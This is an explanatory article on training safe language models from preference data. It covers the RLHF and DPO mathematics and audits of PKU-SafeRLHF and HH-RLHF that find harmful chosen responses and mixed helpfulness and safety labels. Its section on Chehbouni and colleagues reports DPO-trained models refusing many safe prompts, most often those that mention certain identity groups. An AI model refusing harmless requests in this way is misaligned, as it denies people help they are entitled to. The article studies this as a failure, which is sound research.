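# Training safe language models on preference data that mixes harmful and helpful labels

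## Why safety preference data mixes harmful and helpful labels

Safety fine-tuning is the stage of training that teaches a language model to decline harmful requests while still helping with ordinary ones. Much of it uses preference data. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, and a person or another model marks one response "chosen" (better) and the other "rejected" (worse). Training then strengthens the model's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one. This makes the model safer only to the extent that the chosen response is the safer one, and in two of the best-known public datasets it often isn't.

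*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes a pair from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University, in which the prompt asks how to conceal a licence plate to steal petrol. The chosen response suggests hiding the plate in the boot of the car. The rejected response only asks whether anything would help. A model trained on this pair learns to favour advice on avoiding identification over a vague reply without any. Neither response gives it an example of refusing.

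### From comparisons to a trained model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a model on good demonstrations. That model writes two responses to each prompt, and annotators pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward model to these choices and train the language model to write responses that get high scores from the reward model.

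Write x for the prompt, y for a response, y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. The reward r(x, y) is a number for how good y is as an answer to x. Nobody observes it directly; annotators supply only comparisons. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that an annotator prefers response y₁ to response y₂:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

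Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three gives 95%. Because only the gap matters, rewards of 6 and 5 predict the same choices as rewards of −5 and −6. Comparisons between responses to a prompt therefore cannot show where on the scale harm begins.

The reward model r_φ is a neural network with adjustable parameters φ. Training minimises

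L_R(φ) = −E[log σ(r_φ(x, y⁺) − r_φ(x, y⁻))]

where E is the average over the pairs in the dataset. The loss falls as the network gives chosen responses higher scores than rejected ones.

The last step concerns the policy, meaning the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability, π(y|x). Let π_θ be the policy in training, with parameters θ, and π_ref the reference policy, a fixed model that π_θ has to stay close to (normally the model from the demonstration stage). The objective is to maximise

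E[r_φ(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

with prompts from the dataset and responses that π_θ itself generates. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average of log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the responses π_θ produces, which is zero when the two policies match. This penalty is an imitation constraint, a training term that penalises departure from a given policy, and β is its strength. It has a good purpose. A reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and the penalty keeps the policy near such text.

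For a given reward r the best possible policy has an exact form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), that is, π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. For each prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π*), so it is highest when π_θ equals π* and the KL divergence is zero.

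The optimal policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows with reward, and a lower β makes that factor grow faster. Suppose the reference policy gives a refusal 80% and a harmful answer 20%, and bad labels have led the reward model to score the harmful answer one point higher. With β = 10, the harmful answer's share rises to about 22%. With β = 1, it rises to about 40%. With β = 0.1, the value Kumar and colleagues used in their experiments, it passes 99.9%. A low β therefore lets the model move far from the reference policy to follow the labels, even when they are wrong, while a high β keeps it near the reference policy, including whatever harm that policy already produces. Some later methods vary β by context for this reason.

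Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x), and put the result into the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses share a prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

L_DPO(θ) = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π_θ(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)))]

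Each term of the form β log(π_θ/π_ref) acts as an implicit reward that measures how much more likely the response has become since training began, scaled by β. Minimising the loss widens the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses.

As training proceeds, DPO gives pairs with reversed labels more weight per example than correctly labelled pairs. It weights each pair by σ(implicit reward of y⁻ minus implicit reward of y⁺), so a pair counts for more when the model currently ranks the two responses in the opposite order to the label. Every pair starts with a weight of one half. Once the model has learned from the good pairs that a refusal beats a harmful answer, the weight of those pairs falls towards zero, while the weight of a pair with its label reversed rises towards one.

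Widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses also doesn't guarantee that the chosen one becomes more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied what they call likelihood displacement, in which both responses lose probability and some third response gains it. In a small experiment, they trained models to prefer "No" over "Never", and the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. In a larger one, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The effect was worst where the model's internal representations of the two responses were similar. So even correct labels can produce a less safe model, and nobody can predict from a single pair exactly what text the trained model will produce, because the pair specifies little more than which of two responses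 is preferred.

### Four faults that all go by the name of noise

Bad labels arise in at least four different ways, and fixing one problem can make another worse. Researchers often attribute them all to "noise".

The simplest cause is annotator error. An annotator misreads the task or clicks the wrong button and records the reverse of the correct label. The probability of this is the flip rate, ε, and confusing instructions raise it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that in early versions of the task, workers had to pick the least harmful answer while trying to provoke harmful ones, which often led to errors. Reversing a flipped label fully corrects the pair. Asking more annotators also helps, as long as each is right more often than not, and a small set of carefully checked labels is enough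 to estimate ε and correct the training loss for it.

In some preference pairs, both responses are harmful and the less harmful one is labelled "chosen". *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the user asks how to break into a government database and steal classified information. Both responses recommend targeted phishing emails, and both are labelled "unsafe" with the highest severity grade. One is still marked as less harmful, because the guidelines require annotators to rank two responses even at the same level of harm, unless the content is nearly identical.

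When both responses in a pair are unsafe, the label may still correctly identify the better one. Reversing it would teach the model to prefer the worse response, and adding annotators would only confirm the original label. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so the training signal is the same as for a good answer and a slightly better one. Fixing this requires a safety label, a yes-or-no judgement on each response by itself. Developers can then drop the pair or add a safe response. Ji and colleagues published such labels alongside their comparisons, so the harm comes from training on the comparisons and ignoring the safety labels.

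Kumar and colleagues describe the labels in this dataset as "effectively inverted". That fits the licence-plate pair, where the rejected response gives no help, but not the dataset as a whole. A truly inverted pair needs a safe rejected response, and their automated judge rated only 2.1% of rejected responses safe. Usually both responses are harmful, and swapping the labels would make most of these pairs worse.

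Preference data can also mix labels because annotators were honestly answering different questions. The best-known case is HH-RLHF, the dataset behind the paper by Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They collected separate comparisons to train for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the helpfulness task, crowdworkers asked for ordinary assistance and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the "red-teaming" task, they tried to draw out bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so the better response in each red-teaming pair is the one they did not pick. The first batch held about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming ones; later batches were almost entirely about helpfulness. Workers used their own ideas of what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

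People who pool the two parts and treat every rejected response as unsafe misread much of the data. Kumar and colleagues describe a pair in which a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The chosen response cheerfully agrees to help and asks what the question is, while the rejected one politely declines to give the address. Neither response is harmful, and the label is defensible if it records which response sounds more willing to help. Using it as a safety label, however, trains the model to refuse less. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict often enough for this to matter. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model (their name for a reward model) trained mainly on one goal did much worse than chance on the other.

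Experts also mix safety with presentation when they choose between answers. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians chose between pairs of medical answers and scored each answer for harmlessness on a five-step scale from −2 to +2. In 46.0% of 5,162 comparisons, the preferred answer scored no higher on harmlessness than the other, and in 4.0% it scored strictly lower. The 46.0% is not an error rate, because 42 of those 46 percentage points are ties, and two equally safe answers also tie. Length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more of the variation in clinicians' choices than accuracy and harmlessness did (a pseudo-R² of 0.588 against 0.551, where higher means a better fit). The preferences therefore carried plenty of information about safety, but at least as much about presentation.

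It is better to keep such labels as judgements of helpfulness and collect separate judgements of safety. Reversing the labels would be a mistake because they are right about helpfulness, which is what developers want on harmless prompts.

Real disagreement between raters is harder to handle than labeling mistakes, because there may be no correct label to recover. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 model responses to mental-health prompts using a shared rubric. Agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (1 for perfect agreement, around 0 for none), ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the rating factors, below the usual minimum of 0.40. It was lowest on suicide and self-harm, where reliable labels matter most for safety. The raters differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a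 five-point scale. In interviews, each described a coherent approach, with one prioritizing safety, another keeping the person engaged, and the third cultural context. Three raters are too few to show how common such disagreement is, but the study shows that careful experts can disagree without any of them making a mistake.

With one label per pair, disagreement between annotators looks the same as labelling error. If 30% of competent annotators prefer the second response, a single recorded label favours it 30% of the time, just as it would if the first response were clearly better and labels were flipped with probability 0.3. A correction for flips would then push the model towards certainty on a question that divides experts. Plain Bradley–Terry training is also doubtful, because it turns the 70–30 split into a reward gap of about 0.85, as if everyone shared the same mild preference. Distinguishing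 disagreement from error requires several labels per pair, and preferably a record of who gave them.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates disagreement caused by failures to carry out the task, ambiguous policy wording and differences in values. A ban on "offensive language", for example, is ambiguous about whether annotators should fail a response that quotes such language in order to teach. Better training and quality control address failures to carry out the task, and clearer wording addresses ambiguity. Differences in values require deciding whose judgement counts or using a method that preserves the range of opinion. Oesterling and colleagues object to the common practice of majority voting because it treats all three causes alike and can silence minority views. They also concede that the line between ambiguity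 and differences in values is blurry, since clarifying a rule often means choosing between values.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

All of these faults are in data collected before training began. Offline reinforcement learning is the study of how to earn more reward from a fixed dataset without generating new data during training. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call whatever produced that dataset the behaviour policy, and note that it may be unknown. For language models, the behaviour policy is the source of the responses, good and bad. DPO in its usual form is offline because the preference pairs are collected before optimisation starts.

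The behaviour policy probably explains why pairs of harmful responses are so common in PKU-SafeRLHF. Ji and colleagues generated the responses with Llama models fine-tuned on a general-purpose instruction-following dataset, and deliberately avoided chat models. Most of the prompts came from models instructed to write harmful questions. Two responses from models that seldom refuse will often both be harmful, which leaves annotators no refusal to choose.

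Behaviour cloning trains a model to imitate its data, so the model copies harmful responses along with helpful ones. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that behaviour cloning assumes an expert produced the data, whereas offline reinforcement learning can use suboptimal examples. However, offline reinforcement learning leaves uncertainty about responses missing from the dataset, because the learner can't try them.

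DPO also involves imitation, because its loss includes the reference policy, π_ref. When the model that generated the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend training π_ref to reproduce the chosen responses. If many of those responses are harmful, harm enters training through both the preference labels and π_ref, since the loss keeps the model close to π_ref.

Relaxing that constraint only where the data is dangerous requires a safety classifier, a model that judges whether a prompt or response is harmful. A flagged context is a prompt, conversation or partial response that the classifier marks as dangerous. A false negative is harmful content that the classifier misses, and a false positive is harmless content that it flags. The false-negative rate is the share of all harmful items that are missed, and the false-positive rate is the share of all harmless items that are flagged.

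A classifier that misses fewer harmful items often flags more harmless ones. When Ji and colleagues tested Meta's classifier Llama Guard on their data, it missed 41% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 5.5% of the harmless ones. Its successor, Llama Guard 2, missed 13% and wrongly flagged 10.7%. In training, a missed item leaves a harmful response for the model to imitate. A false alarm can push the model away from a good answer and towards over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests.

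## Measuring how much of a dataset is mislabelled

The right repair for a preference dataset depends on which faults it has and how common they are. Both can be estimated by auditing the dataset before training. An audit costs far less than relabelling everything by hand, because a safety classifier can check most of the labels while people check a sample.

### Carrying out an audit

1. Write down the safety policy, with rulings on the awkward cases.
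2. Label every response separately as safe or unsafe, without showing the labeller (a person or a classifier) which response was chosen.
3. Count how many pairs fall into each of the four combinations of safe and unsafe.
4. Draw a random sample from the same dataset and have people label it carefully under the same policy. This is the clean set.
5. Use the clean set to measure how often the classifier is wrong, and correct its counts.

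The policy defining harm is set first because the measured share of mislabelled data depends on it. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues had annotators judge each question and response together, so a safe reply to a dangerous question counts as safe. A response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 19 categories, which range from violence to copyright infringement. Annotators using a narrower policy would label less of the same text as harmful.

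The four combinations call for different treatment:

| | Rejected response unsafe | Rejected response safe |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response safe | The label teaches safety | The label probably reflects helpfulness |
| Chosen response unsafe | The label picks the lesser harm at best | The label is inverted for safety |

### Correcting the classifier's count

The share of responses that a classifier flags is usually not the share that are unsafe. Sensitivity is the fraction of unsafe responses it flags (one minus the false-negative rate), and specificity is the fraction of safe responses it leaves alone (one minus the false-positive rate). If p is the true share of unsafe responses, then

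flagged rate = p · sensitivity + (1 − p) · (1 − specificity)

and solving for p gives

p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the classifier flags 20% of responses as unsafe, with sensitivity 0.85 and specificity 0.95. The true rate is (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.85 − 0.05), or 18.75%. In 1,000 responses, about 188 are unsafe. The classifier catches about 159 of them, misses about 28, and wrongly flags about 41 safe ones. The 200 flagged responses are close to the true total because the misses and false flags nearly cancel, but about a fifth of the flagged responses are safe.

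When harm is fairly rare, the estimate depends more on specificity than on sensitivity. Lowering specificity to 0.90 in this example cuts the estimate to 13.3%, while lowering sensitivity to 0.80 raises it only to 20%. With a specificity of 0.80, false alarms would account for every flag and the estimate would be zero.

The size of the clean set limits the precision. When the dataset is large enough to pin down the flagged rate, the variance of the estimate is approximately

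[p² · Var(sensitivity) + (1 − p)² · Var(specificity)] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

With 200 unsafe and 200 safe responses in the clean set, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points and a 95% range of roughly 15.5% to 22%.

A very weak classifier can't give a usable estimate, because the denominator becomes tiny. When Ji and colleagues tested OpenAI's Moderation API on their data, it caught only 5% of unsafe items and wrongly flagged 0.2% of safe ones. The denominator is then 0.05 − 0.002 = 0.048, so a one-percentage-point error in the flagged rate moves the estimate by 21 points.

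Correcting the totals also doesn't sort individual pairs into the right cells of the table. If the errors are independent, the classifier in the example correctly labels both responses in only 81% (0.95 × 0.85) of pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. Anyone who needs the four cells should check whole pairs by hand.

### Two datasets with opposite faults

Kumar and colleagues audited PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF to build PiKacHHU, a cleaned combination of the two. They took 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge each response under a policy covering dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment.

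The judge rated 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe, compared with 6.6% in HH-RLHF. It rated 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF safe, compared with 2.1% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs (11.8%).

These figures determine all four cells. In PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, the chosen response is safe in 17.8% of pairs and 16.0% of pairs passed the filter, so both responses are safe in the remaining 1.8%. The rejected response is safe in 2.1% of pairs, so in about 0.3% it is safe and the chosen one isn't.

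| Chosen / rejected | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe / unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Safe / safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe / unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Unsafe / safe (inverted) | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Inverted pairs, in which the label favours an unsafe response over a safe one, are rare in both datasets. Among pairs with exactly one safe response, about 2% are inverted in PKU-SafeRLHF and nearly 20% in HH-RLHF, but HH-RLHF has few such pairs. Correcting flipped labels would therefore leave most of both datasets unchanged.

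The datasets fail in opposite ways mainly because their prompts differ. PKU-SafeRLHF consists largely of harmful requests given to models that rarely refuse. Most of HH-RLHF comes from the helpfulness task, where both responses to a prompt such as a cooking question will normally be safe.

The exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on a single machine judge. Kumar and colleagues found that the judge agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 responses, but those responses were their trained models' answers to safety benchmarks. The judge may be more or less accurate on the two datasets.

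They also checked 100 responses that the judge had labelled unsafe and 100 that it had labelled safe. Of these labels, 99 of the "unsafe" ones were correct, but only 87 of the "safe" ones were. These figures don't directly give the judge's sensitivity, which also depends on how common each label is in the whole collection. If the same check on HH-RLHF's rejected responses produced the same results, the share that is actually safe would be 0.872 × 0.87 + 0.128 × 0.01, or about 76%, instead of the 87.2% labelled safe.

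Harmful responses that the judge misses matter more than the overall rate, because they end up as chosen responses in the supposedly clean data. The same judge later scored the trained models, so any blind spot would affect both the training and the test. Other judges would have kept a different set of pairs. On the same 200 responses, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with humans 91% of the time, Llama Guard 2 84.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 82%.

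### Checking the judge against the dataset's own labels

PKU-SafeRLHF already includes safety labels, which provide a second judgement without new annotation. Ji and colleagues employed 28 full-time annotators and showed them GPT-4's recommended label and reasoning for each response. They decided whether the response was safe and, if not, which kinds of harm it involved and how severe the harm was. The annotators then compared the two responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and gave an overall preference.

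GPT-4 checked 20% of the labelled data, and a batch needed an 80% pass rate to proceed. Human inspectors and then researchers checked further samples against an 85% standard. Crowdworkers agreed with the researchers 83.8% of the time and with GPT-4 82.3% of the time. Independent judges would probably agree less often, because these annotators had already seen GPT-4's assessments.

The published labels and Kumar and colleagues' judge may disagree substantially. The judge rated 90% of the PKU-SafeRLHF responses unsafe, averaged over chosen and rejected responses, while Ji and colleagues' classifier results imply that only about half of the items in their test set were unsafe. The judge isn't necessarily wrong, because that test set may have been balanced on purpose and Kumar and colleagues used only part of the full dataset. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the published labels on the same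 responses would be an easy way to find out whether they disagree.

### Failed answers that pass as harmless

A yes-or-no safety label also hides a fault that is very common in HH-RLHF. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the red-teaming part by hand. They read 400 conversations to develop categories, then labelled a random 10% of the 42,000 conversations that crowdworkers had chosen as less harmful.

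Only 11.8% of the responses were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 43.7% were harmful, and annotators had picked them only because the alternative was worse. In the remaining 44.5%, the model produced nonsense, repeated the request or didn't understand it. A binary safety filter would keep these failures as good examples.

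With about 4,200 conversations, sampling error is around 1.5 percentage points either way. The labelling is a bigger source of uncertainty. The researchers did it themselves and read each conversation once, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed.

Their 43.7% is far higher than the 6.6% of unsafe chosen responses that Kumar and colleagues found in HH-RLHF, mostly because the two teams audited different data. The 43.7% excludes the helpfulness part, which Chehbouni and colleagues put at about 73% of the dataset. If every chosen response in that part were safe, the harmful share of the whole dataset would be about 12%, still nearly twice 6.6%. The restriction to single-turn conversations and the judge's tendency to miss harm may explain some of the rest.

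To see what models learn from this data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B with DPO. They chose older models so that any safety behaviour would come from the dataset. They tested the models on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe prompts that resemble them. Models trained only on the helpfulness part hardly ever refused. Those trained on the full dataset refused 44% to 63% of the unsafe prompts, but also 16% to 34% of the safe ones.

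Some of the detected refusals of unsafe prompts may not be real refusals, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and the models had also learned to apologise for not understanding. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the outputs of the GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% for the one trained on helpfulness alone. The models seem to have learned to imitate the failed answers as well as the real refusals.

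The uneven distribution of identity terms across the prompts caused a further problem. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-teaming part, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness part. The GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. After the researchers removed every pair whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 34% to 23% for GPT-2 and from 26% to 21% for OPT, but rose by one percentage point for Pythia. All three models refused fewer unsafe prompts after the removal.

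Checking labels one at a time won't reveal whether a dataset associates a group's name with refusal, because every label could be correct even if the dataset as a whole creates that association. An audit should therefore also count how often each topic and group appears in the harmful and harmless prompts.

### Estimating errors without a clean set

Careful human labelling is expensive at scale. Google's Jigsaw unit paid 1.5 cents per judgement for a dataset of about two million online comments with seven kinds of label, so collecting ten judgements per label on every comment would cost around $2 million. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to estimate labelling errors without any checked labels.

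Their tool, Docta, turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. It assumes that a text and its nearest neighbours have the same true label, so any disagreement among their recorded labels must come from labelling errors.

With two classes, the calculation needs only the frequency of a few patterns. Let p be the true share of unsafe texts, a the probability that a safe text carries the label "unsafe", and b the probability that an unsafe text does. If errors are independent, then for a text and its two nearest neighbours:

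P(the first label is "unsafe") = (1 − p)a + pb

P(the first two are both "unsafe") = (1 − p)a² + pb²

P(all three are "unsafe") = (1 − p)a³ + pb³

Counting the left-hand sides in the data leaves three equations with three unknowns. For p = 0.3, a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the frequencies are 34%, 25% and 21.9%. If the labels were unrelated to the text, they would be 34%, 11.6% and 3.9%. Swapping "safe" and "unsafe" gives a second solution that fits equally well, so the method also requires assuming that the labels are better than chance.

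The first equation is the one used for the prevalence correction, but with the recorded labels in place of the classifier, so b is their sensitivity and 1 − a is their specificity. To find individual errors, Docta scores each label by how well it matches the neighbours' labels and lists the worst matches first. The estimated error rates determine how many labels from the top of the list to flag as likely errors.

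Zhu and colleagues flagged an average of 6.16% of labels across 11 datasets. They flagged 4.46% in an early release of PKU-SafeRLHF, 12.36% in Anthropic's separate red-team dataset, and 15.11% in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. People did not fully verify these errors. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the equations gave higher error rates than the list of flagged labels, with 12.5% of safe responses labelled "unsafe" and 10.7% of unsafe ones labelled "safe". Zhu and colleagues describe the cleaning as conservative, so 4.46% is probably too low if their assumptions hold.

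Zhu and colleagues split each HH-RLHF pair and labelled the preferred conversation "harmless" and the other "harmful". They estimate that harmful and harmless conversations then had the same 49.8% chance of being labelled "harmful", so the labels carry no information about whether a conversation is harmful. The 15.11% figure for HH-RLHF therefore can't be the rate at which annotators made mistakes. The prevalence correction can't be applied either, because it would divide by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is zero. Zhu and colleagues mostly blame the splitting for the uninformative labels, since both conversations in a pair can be harmful.

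The assumption about neighbours is also doubtful for safety data. A refusal and a set of instructions on the same topic may lie close together because they share so many words. If annotators consistently misjudge one kind of text, such as lessons that quote slurs, the neighbours' labels will all match and the method will miss the errors. I expect Docta to be more useful for choosing which labels people should check than for estimating an overall error rate.

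### When disagreement is error

Annotators who disagree may have made mistakes or may hold different standards. One way to tell is to check whether each annotator agrees with their own earlier answers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran this check on PRISM, a dataset in which people scored model responses on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 19.9% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which is hard to explain as a value judgement.

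Their best-known claim, that removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, has weaker support. It uses a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts, where a few votes can change the majority. The raters saw no responses, so the result isn't an error rate for preference pairs.

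"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning here. For each rater, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much the scores varied within a harm theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random sets of that rater's scores. A rater who carefully separates mild self-harm prompts from severe ones can therefore count as inconsistent, while one who gives them all similar scores counts as consistent.

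The detailed results also suggest a smaller effect. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which may be where the published figure comes from.

The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm on average, so removing the other half makes the labels stricter. A developer may want stricter labels, but removing those raters is partly a policy choice and shouldn't be called noise removal.

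Li and colleagues instead treat disagreement in the same ratings as information about people's values. They found that raters with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm scores, while more educated raters gave lower ones. But personal traits explained only 2.3% of the variation, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included, compared with 27.3% for features of the prompt. Much of the disagreement could still come from values that the survey didn't measure, or from carelessness.

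Repeating questions gives more direct evidence and costs little. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and at least 15–20 repeats per annotator. A 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 task with 10,000 judgements.

If an annotator independently records the wrong safety label with probability ε each time, two of their labels for the same item will differ with probability 2ε(1 − ε), which is 18% when ε = 0.1. Two annotators with the same standards and flip rate would also disagree on 18% of items. If they actually disagree on 30%, the other 12 percentage points suggest different standards, which more careful labelling won't fix. If random slips were the only cause of the 16.2% disagreement between crowdworkers and researchers in PKU-SafeRLHF, the same formula would give a flip rate of about 9%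 for each group.

Repeating items won't reveal an annotator who consistently misunderstands the policy, because that person's answers will match. Finding these errors requires comparing labels with the clean set or asking annotators to explain their decisions.

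## Dropping or relabelling suspect pairs

For each suspect pair an audit finds, developers can drop it, reverse its label, or have someone label it again. Dropping is the only option that doesn't require knowing the right label. Reversing keeps the pair, but adds an error wherever the original label was right. Labelling again costs the most, but a new labeller can give an answer that the original comparison didn't allow, such as "both responses are unsafe".

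| Fault | Drop | Reverse | Label again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator error | Removes the error and a usable pair | Repairs the pair | Repairs it if the new labeller is more careful |
| Both responses harmful | Removes the harmful example | Can't help: either order rewards a harmful response | Helps if labellers can reject both |
| Label records helpfulness | Loses a useful judgement | Makes the helpfulness label wrong | Adds a separate safety label |
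| Real disagreement | Loses a contested case | Swaps one opinion for another | Shows how opinion divides |

Even for simple annotator errors, reversing suspect labels helps only when more than half of them are backwards. Suppose a fraction q of n suspect pairs are labelled backwards, and every pair has the same influence on training. Keeping the pairs is then worth n(1 − 2q) correct pairs, reversing them is worth n(2q − 1), and dropping them is worth zero. With 100 suspect pairs, reversing is worth 20 correct pairs if q = 0.6, but does as much damage as adding 20 backwards pairs if q = 0.4.

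Safety labels make it easier to decide whether to drop or relabel a pair. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a filter that drops a pair if the chosen response is too risky or if the two responses have similar risk scores. SafeDPO, a training method summarised in *BSO* (2026), reverses the preference only when the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, so it leaves pairs of harmful responses unchanged.

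### Matching the repair to the fault

Developers without safety labels can look for suspect pairs by comparing the preference labels with the scores of several reward models. Yeh, Tao and colleagues did this for HH-RLHF with a committee of eight reward models in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024). None of the eight agreed with the label for 7.1% of pairs, and only one to three agreed for another 18.7%. Together, these pairs make up 25.8% of the dataset, with a higher share in the harmlessness part (39.0%) than in the helpfulness part (21.0%).

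To find out why, three annotators read 160 pairs, spread evenly over the two parts and four levels of agreement. They could answer "both are good" or "both are bad" as well as picking a winner. Their explanations pointed to six sources of unreliability:

- mislabelling, as when the chosen reply to a request for date ideas other than board games suggested board games again
- subjective questions, such as requests for travel tips
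- different criteria, such as whether a direct answer beats a follow-up question
- different thresholds for what counts as good enough
- harmful suggestions in both responses
- false or irrelevant content in both responses

Mislabelling accounted for 64% of the cases where the whole committee and most of the annotators rejected the label. In another 18%, both responses were harmful, false or irrelevant, so reversing the label couldn't fix the pair.

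Yeh and colleagues used these findings to build an automatic method called Source-Aware Cleaning. It reverses a label when no reward model agrees with it. It drops harmlessness pairs with one to three votes, because annotators often judged both responses in these pairs to be bad. It keeps all other pairs, including helpfulness pairs with few votes, where the disagreement is often a matter of taste. The group sizes imply that the method reverses about 7% of the dataset and drops about 8%.

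They then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO, once on the original data and once on the cleaned data. GPT-4o rated the cleaned-data model's response as better than or equal to the other model's on 77% of 100 prompts. With three other training methods, the figure was 71% to 73%. These figures include ties, and with 100 prompts the sampling error is about eight percentage points either way.

Yeh and colleagues also report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%. But they tested each model on its own dataset's test set, and cleaning probably makes the test easier by removing or reversing disputed labels. Neither result measures how often the model gives harmful responses.

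Two of the researchers later compared dropping and reversing directly. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, some of them using a committee of six reward models. A separate reward model scored the responses of the trained models, with higher scores being better:

| Treatment | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 6.32 |
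| Drop if most of the committee rejects the label | 7.29 | 8.48 |
| Reverse if most reject it | 7.01 | 3.18 |
| Drop if all reject it | 6.28 | 3.27 |
| Reverse if all reject it | 6.84 | 3.20 |

Reversing labels worked fairly well on HH-RLHF and very badly on PKU-SafeRLHF. Yeh and Li attribute the poor result to pairs in which both responses are harmful, where reversing the label can't help. This fits the audit by Kumar and colleagues, whose judge rated most of the chosen responses and nearly all of the rejected ones in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe.

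One of the PKU-SafeRLHF results is hard to explain, though. Dropping the pairs that the whole committee rejected cut the score to 3.27, even though the majority rule, which also drops all of those pairs, raised it to 8.48. Two other reward models also rated the resulting model below the one trained on uncleaned data, so the choice of evaluator doesn't explain the drop. Training may vary a lot from run to run, in which case the exact scores deserve little weight.

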